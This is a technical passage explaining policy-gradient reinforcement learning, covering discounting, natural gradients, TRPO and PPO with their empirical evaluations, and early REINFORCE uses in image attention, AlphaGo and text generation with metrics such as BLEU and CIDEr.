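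In four-legged walking, λ = 0.96 with a value function gave the best results. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the ground, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. One-step estimates, with λ = 0, had too much bias and performed poorly. The comparisons on these last two tasks used only five runs per setting and few values of λ, so they support bootstrapping over several steps more strongly than any exact value of λ.

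The order of the updates matters too. Schulman and colleagues updated the policy before refitting the critic to the same data. If the critic had first fit that data perfectly, every temporal-difference error would have been zero and the policy would not have changed.

In language-model training with PPO, the critic is usually a second copy of the model that predicts a value at each token. Lambert gives γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 as common settings, so the temporal-difference error from 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The final reward therefore influences the early tokens of a long reply almost entirely through the critic's predictions. With λ = 1, the critic would be only a baseline, and its errors would add variance but no bias.

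### The objection to discounting

The policy gradient theorem includes a discount that most implementations leave out. Written as an average over episodes, the gradient of discounted expected reward is

∇J_γ(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where Q_γ is the discounted return from step t onwards. The usual update discounts the rewards inside Q_γ but omits the outer factor, γ^t. Sutton and Barto credit Philip Thomas with first noticing, in 2014, that discounted episodic tasks require this factor. Including it can nearly stop learning late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007.

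Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the usual update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example is the two-decision task above, in which expected reward is pq. The reward arrives one step after the first decision and immediately after the second, so the usual update is γp(1 − p)q for θ_1 and pq(1 − q) for θ_2. The correct gradient has the factor γ in both components if reward is discounted and in neither if it is not.

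If the update were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the update's first component with respect to θ_2 would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ_1. The first derivative is γp(1 − p)q(1 − q), and the second is the same expression without γ. At p = q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, they are 0.056 and 0.0625. They differ at every value of the parameters when γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

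Nota and Thomas constructed a task where the update, which is not a gradient, leads to the worst policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state. At the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. Always choosing A maximizes both the first reward and the total reward.

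With γ = 0, the usual update uses only the immediate reward at each decision. The first decision contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training moves towards always choosing B, which gives a first reward of −1 and a total of −99. The correct discounted gradient would give the second decision a weight of zero and favour A. A discount of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas state that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher when episodes are long.

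They also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the outer factor. Only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission, and two made false claims about the gradient. The theorem concerns what happens as the policy changes and the distribution of the data changes with it, so it does not extend to every detail of these algorithms. PPO, for example, repeatedly optimises an objective on a fixed batch of data, and that objective does have a gradient.

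The usual update is easier to defend as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient. In the two-decision task, it differs from that gradient only in its first component, by (1 − γ)p(1 − p)q. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that in finite tasks the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If training raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, the undiscounted gradient converges to zero, as it would under ordinary gradient ascent. However, the constant grows with the number of states and the largest possible return, so a fixed γ of 0.99 can still produce a large error in a long task, which is consistent with the earlier examples.

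Language-model training normally sets γ to 1, so omitting the factor γ^t, which equals 1 at every token, changes nothing. With exact advantages and fresh samples, the update is the true gradient of expected reward. Setting λ below 1 doesn't make the omission matter, although it adds bias if the critic is inaccurate. The omission would matter again if developers reintroduced discounting, such as for models that act in many separate steps.

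## Limiting the size of each update: natural gradients, TRPO and PPO

The policy gradient gives a direction in which to change the parameters, but not how far to change them. The natural gradient, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and PPO set the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, instead of how much it changes the parameters.

### Why a bad step is hard to undo

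A policy generates its own training data, so a step that is too large also changes what the policy learns from next. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset can recover from such a step because the next batch contains the same kinds of examples as before.

The two-reply model writes A with probability 0.8. If it writes B and the program applies the plain REINFORCE estimate of −8 with a learning rate of 1, the parameter θ falls from 1.39 to −6.61 and the probability of A falls to 0.0013, or about once in 750 replies. The true gradient shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0013. Supervised training on a fixed set of replies, 80 per cent of them A, would recover quickly from the same mistake, because the gradient of the average log-probability is 0.8 − p, or about 0.8 at that point.

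When OpenAI announced PPO in 2017, it described progress as hopelessly slow with small steps and prone to catastrophic drops with large ones.

No single learning rate suits every point in training, because equal changes in a parameter can have very different effects on the policy. Raising θ by 1 takes p from 0.5 to 0.73 if θ starts at 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 if θ starts at 5. The KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is 0.12 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second.

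The units of a parameter also affect how far an update moves the policy. Suppose a program stores φ = θ/10 instead of θ. The derivative with respect to φ is 10 times as large, and each change in φ moves θ by 10 times as much, so the same learning rate moves the policy 100 times as far. Kakade (2002) criticised the ordinary gradient rule for this dependence in *A Natural Policy Gradient*.

### The natural gradient

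The remedy is to look for the step that raises expected reward most for a given change in behaviour. Let g be the gradient ∇J(θ) and Δ the change in the parameters. For a small step, expected reward rises by about g·Δ, so the problem is to

maximise g·Δ subject to D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_(θ+Δ)) ≤ δ,

where the divergence is an average over the states that the policy visits, and δ is a small limit.

We can approximate the divergence by expanding log π_(θ+Δ) around θ. The first-order term is −Δ times the average score, which is zero. The second-order term is ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where

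F = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ].

This is the *Fisher information matrix*. It has an entry for each pair of parameters, and the entry is the average product of their two scores. At the best step, g must be parallel to the gradient of the divergence, which is FΔ. Otherwise some small adjustment to Δ would increase g·Δ without increasing the divergence. Therefore

Δ = c F⁻¹g, with c = √(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)).

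The vector F⁻¹g is the *natural gradient*, and c stretches it until the step uses the whole allowance δ.

With one parameter, F is the average squared score, which is p(1 − p) for the logistic policy, and the step length is √(2δ/F). For δ = 0.01, the step length is 0.28 at θ = 0 and 1.73 at θ = 5. The first step produces the intended divergence of 0.01, but the second produces only about 0.006, because the approximation becomes less accurate as the parameter step grows.

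Kakade adapted the natural gradient from work by Shun-ichi Amari and measured the length of a step directly with the Fisher matrix. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) derived the natural gradient from a limit on the KL divergence.

Kakade also showed that the natural gradient equals the best-fitting weights w in the compatible approximations of Sutton and colleagues, because setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives Fw = ∇J. In the earlier example with three equally likely actions, the scores were 1, 0 and −1, the gradient was 4/3 and the best-fitting weight was w = 2. The average squared score is 2/3, so the natural gradient is (4/3)/(2/3) = 2, the same as w. For a common class of policies, Kakade showed that a very long step along the natural gradient makes the policy choose the action with the highest fitted value, while the ordinary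 gradient leads only to an action that is better than average.

One of Kakade's experiments used a system with two states, where staying in one earned a reward of 1 per step and staying in the other earned 2. The policy initially spent 80 per cent of its time in the poorer state. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy learned to stay in the poorer state faster than it learned to stay in the richer one. Visits to the richer state fell from 20 per cent to as little as 0.00001 per cent, and the average reward stayed at 1 for a very long time. The natural gradient reached the best policy about 10 million times sooner. Kakade computed these gradients exactly, so noise did not cause the slow learning. A program that relied on samples would have done even worse, because it would hardly ever have visited the richer state.

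Kakade also tested the method on Tetris, using features such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes. A value-based method improved quickly but then collapsed. The ordinary gradient performed poorly, while the natural gradient improved greatly without collapsing. On a board half as high, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

### The importance ratio and the surrogate objective

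A program that wants to take larger steps, or several steps from one batch of data, needs to predict how a changed policy would perform. It can reweight the old actions by their importance ratios:

ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

The *surrogate objective* is the average advantage of the old actions, weighted by these ratios:

L(θ) = E[ ρ_t(θ) A_t ],

where π_old generated the states and actions and A_t is the advantage under π_old. When the two policies are the same, the gradient of ρ_t is the score of the action, so the gradient of L is the policy gradient. As the policies move apart, the ratios correct for the new action probabilities, but the states still come from the old policy.

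The two-decision task shows the resulting error. The policy continues with probability p and then makes the right choice with probability q, so expected reward is pq. Suppose the old policy has p = q = 0.5 and therefore an expected reward of 0.25. Adding the surrogate, summed over the two decisions, gives the prediction

0.25 + 0.5(p − 0.5) + 0.5(q − 0.5).

The true value, pq, differs from the prediction by (p − 0.5)(q − 0.5). If an update raises p to 0.9 and lowers q to 0.2, which can happen when the decisions share parameters, the predicted reward is 0.30 but the true reward is 0.18. After the update, the policy reaches the second decision more often but is worse at it.

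With a step one-tenth as large, p is 0.54 and q is 0.47. The prediction is 0.255 and the true value is 0.2538, so the update is now an improvement. The predicted gain falls tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, while the error falls a hundredfold, from 0.12 to 0.0012.

### Kakade and Langford's improvement bound

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how small a step has to be for a guaranteed improvement. They started from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

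J(π_new) − J(π_old) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_old(s_t, a_t) ], with trajectories from π_new.

Each advantage is an expected temporal-difference error, so the values of later states cancel in the sum, as in generalized advantage estimation with λ = 1. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old value of the starting state.

This formula needs states from the new policy, which the program has not yet run. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, limits the difference by mixing the old policy with a candidate π′ that favours actions with high estimated advantages:

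π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π′.

Let Ā be the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that the old policy visits, and let M be the largest size of that average in any single state. Then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × [ Ā − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The term with Ā is the surrogate's predicted gain, and the other term accounts for the change in the states visited. The new policy visits the same states as the old one until it first takes an action from π′, so the surrogate evaluates that first action correctly. An error requires at least two such actions in a trajectory, so for small α it grows with α². The error in the two-decision task was also a product of two changes.

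With γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and M = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if α is below about 0.006. The largest guaranteed gain is about 0.0014, at α = 0.003. The bound has to cover the worst case, and Kakade and Langford state that one can construct a two-state example in which it is exact.

Conservative policy iteration improves its performance measure at every update, with high probability, and stops after a number of updates that doesn't depend on the number of states. But the mixture of policies it produces is awkward in practice because a program must keep all the earlier candidate policies or train a new network to imitate the mixture. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the algorithm still has no version for approximate values that keeps the guarantee of improvement at every step.

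### TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies. With L now denoting the surrogate summed over discounted steps,

J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) + L(π_new) − C max_s D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new), with C = 4γM / (1 − γ)²,

where M is now the largest absolute advantage of any action. If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is J(π_old). The policy that maximises the right-hand side is therefore at least as good as the old policy.

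Taken literally, the bound permits only minute steps. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.01 in some state would carry a penalty of 396. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit:

maximise L(π_new) subject to average D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ.

This *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be a reasonable guide. TRPO limits the average divergence over the visited states, because limiting it in every state would be impractical. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm people run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a guarantee for the average limit, but the guarantee only bounds how far performance can fall in a single update.

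The theory is still used for language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to training with verifiable rewards and notes that the bound also holds when the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped.

Each TRPO update begins by collecting trajectories and estimating the value of each action. The program then computes the natural-gradient direction. For the 33,500-parameter network in the Atari experiments, the full Fisher matrix would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing it by using the *conjugate gradient* method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Finally, the program scales the step to the KL limit, then shortens it if the actual divergence between the old and new policies is too large or the surrogate has not improved.

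TRPO differs from Kakade's natural gradient method mainly in that it enforces the KL limit at every update, whereas Kakade's method multiplies the natural gradient by a chosen step size. Schulman and colleagues compared the two methods on cart-pole balancing and three simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk. They set δ to 0.01 for TRPO and used the best of several step sizes for the natural gradient. In results averaged over five runs, TRPO solved all four tasks, while the natural gradient did well on cart-pole and swimming but never learned to hop or walk forward.

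Cart-pole was the only task small enough to test a limit on the largest divergence in any state. Learning was somewhat slower with this limit than with a limit on the average divergence, but overall performance was similar, which gives some support to using the average as an approximation.

TRPO also learned to play seven Atari games from screen images. It scored higher than deep Q-learning on four of them, including Enduro (534.6 against 470), but lower on Breakout (10.8 against 168). A variant, which restarted the simulator from visited states and tried several actions from each, scored 34.2 on Breakout. Schulman and colleagues ran each version only once per game, so the scores are mainly evidence that the same method can work on both robots and games.

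### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is relatively complicated. It is also incompatible with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a method that needed only ordinary gradients and still allowed several passes over each batch. Their main proposal was to change the surrogate itself:

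L_clip(θ) = E[ min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ].

Here Â_t is an estimated advantage, usually from generalized advantage estimation. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. The minimum then takes the lower of the two products. With ε = 0.2, the cases outside the clip range are as follows.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Minimum | Gradient |
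|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 × score |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 × score |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

When a good action has become 1.5 times as probable, the objective equals the constant 1.2, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a bad action whose probability has halved. In both cases the policy has moved far enough in the right direction. But if a bad action has become 1.5 times as probable, the policy has moved the wrong way and the gradient remains, so training can correct the mistake. Without the minimum, the clip would remove this gradient too.

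When a program begins to train on a fresh batch, the current policy is still the policy that generated the data. Every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. The gradient of a ratio is ρ_t times the score, and the gradient of the objective is therefore

∇L_clip(θ_old) = E[ Â_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

This is REINFORCE with an estimated advantage in place of reward minus baseline. PPO follows this rule exactly if the program takes one step per batch and then discards the data. In the robot experiments, however, each batch had 2,048 time steps, and the program made ten passes over it in groups of 64. This gave 320 updates per batch, and the ratios were all exactly 1 only for the first update.

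The clip limits relative changes in probability. An action's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before its gradient disappears, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Later methods for language models alter the clip range, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method without clipping.

The PPO paper also tested a version with a penalty instead of a clip:

L_KL(θ) = E[ ρ_t Â_t − β D_KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ].

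The weight β can adapt during training. After each policy update, the program halves β if the divergence is less than two-thirds of a target and doubles it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. This penalty limits the change from the policy that generated the current batch, which is updated throughout training, while the KL penalty in RLHF limits the change from a frozen reference model.

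### Clipping, a KL penalty or neither

Schulman and colleagues compared these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with a million time steps of training and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clip | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
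| Clip | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | best of three targets (0.01) | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | best of four weights (β = 3) | 0.72 |

The score without any limit is below zero because the policy for one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, became much worse than random. All versions made ten passes over each batch at the same learning rate, so the comparison shows only that unrestricted updates fail at those settings. The difference between the best clip and the best KL penalty is much smaller, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for it.

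PPO also outperformed TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared it with A2C, a simpler actor–critic method, and ACER, a more complicated one that reuses old data. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 30 games, against 18 for ACER. ACER more often had the better final policy, with the highest average reward over the last 100 episodes in 28 games, against 19 for PPO.

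### How much of the improvement comes from the clip?

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine techniques besides the clipped objective in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The clipped objective had been the usual explanation for why PPO outperformed TRPO. The code also divided rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, normalised the robot's observations, initialised the networks in a special way, clipped changes in the value function and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. None of these *code-level details* is specific to PPO's way of updating the policy.

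Engstrom and colleagues removed the details from PPO and added them to TRPO. They also trained a version of PPO with the details but without the clip. Each average reward in the table comes from at least 80 trained policies.

| Task | PPO | PPO, no details | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,292 | 2,735 | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,371 |
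| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 586 | 1,030 | 831 |

On Hopper, PPO led TRPO by 470 points, and adding the implementation details to TRPO reduced the lead to 47. On Walker, the same change removed about half the lead, and PPO without the details was slightly worse than plain TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 points. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The Hopper results strongly support this, but on Humanoid the choice of algorithm affected the score more than adding the details to PPO did. TRPO with the details also had an extra feature, a KL limit that could change during training.

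Differences in tuning may explain why the results without the clip seem to contradict the score of −0.39 in the PPO paper. Engstrom and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each version, and the rates without the clip were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. They also searched for the best combination of details for the version without the clip, whereas PPO used the standard ones. So on these tasks, careful tuning and smaller steps can replace much of what the clip does, though not all of it on Walker, where PPO with the clip was clearly better.

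### What clipping does not guarantee

Ratios can still move outside the clipping range. An action with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.1 still has its full gradient, and a single large update could take the ratio to 1.5. The clip then removes the gradient but does not bring the ratio back. Updates from other samples can push it further, because all actions share the network's parameters. So can the optimiser, which usually carries over part of earlier gradients. In Humanoid training runs, Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε.

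The objective also does not directly limit the KL divergence. If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence in any state could not exceed −log 0.8, or about 0.22. But the ratios do leave this range, and the objective includes only the actions that the old policy sampled. Engstrom and colleagues still measured a small average divergence with well-tuned settings. The divergence rose throughout training without the code-level details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The size of PPO's steps therefore depends on the whole training setup as well as on ε.

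Keeping the ratios within the range would not guarantee improvement either. The clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, but the surrogate can exceed the true change in reward. In the two-decision task, suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q falls to 0.41. All four ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Even with exact advantages, the predicted reward rises from 0.25 to 0.255 while the true reward falls to 0.246.

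Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, identified three ways standard PPO fails outside the usual robot and Atari benchmarks. Changing the surrogate objective or the way the policy is represented prevented these failures.

Limiting the size of each update also does not help a policy find rewards it has not yet reached. Kakade and Langford described a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs on the order of 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until then a sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

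### How accurate are the gradients?

All these methods assume that the estimated gradient resembles the true one. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested this assumption for PPO and TRPO on simulated robots. At several points in training, they computed gradients from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical batch, and compared them with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. They measured the match by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

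The agreement was poor and worsened as training progressed, especially on Humanoid, the hardest task. The similarity was sometimes zero or negative, yet the policies kept improving. One possible reason is that errors in different directions partly cancel over many small updates, while even a weak tendency in the right direction accumulates. Ilyas and colleagues did not establish whether this explains the improvement, and they describe the role of gradient quality as largely unexplored.

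They also tested the critic. On Walker, it fitted its training targets well, but its predictions differed from the true returns by about 50 per cent. A baseline fitted to the true returns would have reduced the variance of the gradient much more. The critic still helped, since policies trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Finally, Ilyas and colleagues moved the Humanoid policy along the direction of its updates and measured both the surrogate and the true reward. The two agreed early in training, but later in training, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more data per update, and so more accurate estimates, the two agreed much better for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the true reward.

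### Why PPO became OpenAI's default

OpenAI made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm in 2017 because it was easy to use and performed well. An engineer can implement it by changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program. It does not require TRPO's conjugate gradients or ACER's store of old data and off-policy corrections. It also works with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value function, which are common in tasks with visual input. For these networks, the training objective adds the value function's squared error, with a negative weight, and often an entropy bonus.

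Reusing each batch also helped, because generating data from a simulated robot or game may take much longer than training the network on it.

PPO also suits large parallel systems, because many copies of the policy can collect data at once. Schulman and colleagues used 128 copies to train a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets. In the hardest version of the task, the humanoid also had to get up while cubes flew at it.

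By 2020, PPO was probably the most widely used on-policy algorithm, according to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of design choices tested on simulated robots. OpenAI's largest demonstration of PPO was OpenAI Five, a system trained with it to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which beat the reigning world champions, OG, that year.

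## REINFORCE in deep learning and text generation before RLHF

From 2014, while other researchers were developing TRPO and PPO for robots and games, several groups used REINFORCE to train neural networks that involved a random choice, either in their output or internally. Text generation became the main application, because generating text involves such a choice at every word.

### Choosing where to look

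An ordinary image classifier processes every pixel, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the image. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) built a network that processes only a few small patches, an approach known as *hard attention*. At each step the network computes the mean of a normal distribution. The program draws a position from that distribution and cuts out a patch there, sharp in the middle and coarser further out. The network combines the patches and then classifies the image.

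Supervised learning can train the classifier because the training data contain the correct label for each image. The data don't contain the best places to look, so Mnih and colleagues trained the choice of position with REINFORCE and a learned baseline. The reward was 1 for a correct classification and 0 otherwise.

One task was to recognise a handwritten digit in a 100 × 100 image that also contained eight fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, the network misclassified 10.8 per cent of test images, compared with 16.5 per cent for a convolutional network with about the same number of parameters. The glimpses gave the network 4,608 numbers per image instead of 10,000 pixels. It chose glimpse positions from a continuous range. When Mnih and colleagues tried a fixed set of positions instead, they had difficulty learning a policy over more than 25 of them, whereas a text generator chooses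 among 10,000 words or more.

### AlphaGo's policy network

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used the same estimator on a larger scale. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network to predict human moves from 30 million positions. It predicted 57 per cent of expert moves correctly. A copy of this network then played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and every move in the game received the update

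Δθ ∝ z ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

This is episodic REINFORCE. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), the baseline was zero in the first round of training. The average result between evenly matched players is also zero, so this is close to subtracting the mean reward. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the training took one day and used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million in total.

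The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the supervised network. Without any search, it won 85 per cent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

The complete AlphaGo program also searched ahead, and the weaker supervised network was better at proposing moves for that search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. *Learning to Play* describes the reasons as still not fully understood. The stronger reinforcement-learning network was more useful for judging positions. Silver and colleagues had it play 30 million games against itself and trained a value network to predict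 the winners, which worked better than a value network based on the supervised policy.

### Why text researchers turned to REINFORCE

A text generator normally learns to predict the next word of a human-written text from the words before it. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified two ways in which this training differs from how people use and evaluate the generator.

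One problem is *exposure bias*. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but when it generates text, it predicts from the words it has already produced. If it makes a mistake on 2 per cent of words, about a third of its 20-word sentences contain at least one, and it has never been trained to continue after a mistake.

The other difference is the measure of success. Training rewards each word separately, while researchers judge the complete output with an automatic metric:

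- BLEU, used for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.
- ROUGE, used for summaries, measures how many of the human summary's word sequences occur in the output.
- CIDEr, used for image captions, compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

These metrics count matching words, so they have no useful derivative. REINFORCE needs only their values, and it trains the model on text the model generates.

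An earlier method, *Data as Demonstrator* (DAD), dealt only with exposure bias. It sometimes replaced the correct preceding word with the model's own prediction, but kept the original text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues objected that if, for example, the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD trains it to write "walk" again.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to work from a random starting policy. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word sentences, and almost all of them get no reward. Their method, *Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce* (MIXER), therefore starts from a supervised model. They compared the two starting points by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words. It was about 50 for a good supervised model and would be about 10,000 for a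 random one. Over two consecutive words, the supervised model has about 2,500 likely options, compared with 100 million for the random one.

For summaries of up to 15 words, the training proceeded as follows:

1. Train the model on human summaries for 20 passes through the data, using ordinary next-word prediction (the *cross-entropy* loss).
2. For five more passes, keep this loss for all but the last two words. Let the model generate those two words itself, compute the ROUGE score of the complete summary, and train the two choices with REINFORCE.
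3. Repeat with the last four words, then the last six, until REINFORCE trains the whole summary.

At first the model only had to finish a nearly complete human sentence, so its samples were close enough to the reference to earn different rewards. The baseline used a linear function of the network's internal state to predict the reward. Combining the two losses without the gradual schedule did not get training started from a randomly initialized model.

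The table compares the methods when the model always picks its most probable next word, known as *greedy* decoding.

| Task and metric | Supervised | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

DAD uses no reward, yet it achieved about 80 per cent of MIXER's gain in translation, so much of MIXER's gain may have come from training the model on its own words. For summaries, DAD made the result worse, so MIXER's gain there more likely came from the reward.

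MIXER mainly improved the metric it was trained on. On summaries, the supervised model had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training with BLEU as the reward raised this to 9.32, but training with ROUGE lowered it to 5.80.

### Self-critical training

MIXER's baseline was a learned prediction. Bahdanau and colleagues went further and trained a full critic for text generation, a successor to MIXER that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, removed the learned prediction altogether. For each image, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The update is

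(r(y) − r(ŷ)) ∇log π_θ(y | x),

where y is the sampled caption, ŷ is the greedy one and r is the CIDEr score. The greedy caption doesn't depend on which caption the program sampled, so it is a valid baseline. It costs one extra generation per image and no extra network. It also compares each sample with what the model would produce in actual use.

The greedy caption's reward differs from the average reward. Early in training, most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, and the gradient was noisier than with a learned baseline. After the first pass through the data, the gradient was generally less noisy than with a learned baseline.

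Rennie and colleagues first compared the methods on a simple model, using the standard MSCOCO caption dataset. The model's CIDEr score, multiplied by 100 as usual, was 90.9 after supervised training. MIXER without a baseline raised it to 101.9, MIXER with its learned baseline to 104.9, and self-critical training to 106.3.

They repeated the comparison on a stronger model, with four runs per method and no gradual schedule. Plain REINFORCE averaged 110.4, REINFORCE with a learned baseline 113.2 and self-critical training 113.8, compared with 97.9 for the best supervised starting model. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the metric, and the greedy baseline scored only 0.6 higher than the learned one. On the official test server, a combination of four self-critical models scored 114.7, against 104.9 for the previous best system.

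The choice of reward had a larger effect than the choice of baseline. The next table shows how much the simple model's scores changed from their supervised level after training on each of four metrics.

| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU-4 | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
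| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most when it was the reward. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics, but training on METEOR lowered the other three. When Rennie and colleagues left the end-of-sentence token out of the CIDEr calculation, the model produced trivial fragments such as "with a".

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) changed the baseline from the greedy caption's reward to the average reward of the other captions sampled for the same image, and reported better results without extra computation. ReMax, a later method for training language models, again uses the greedy baseline.

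### Better BLEU, same human ratings

All these results use automatic metrics. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) also reports human ratings of the system's translations. After supervised training, Google's engineers trained the system further with REINFORCE. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, and the baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. The engineers kept a small supervised term in the objective to stabilise training.

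For English to French, the average BLEU score of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. Google then combined eight models for each version of the English–French system and had people rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
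| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

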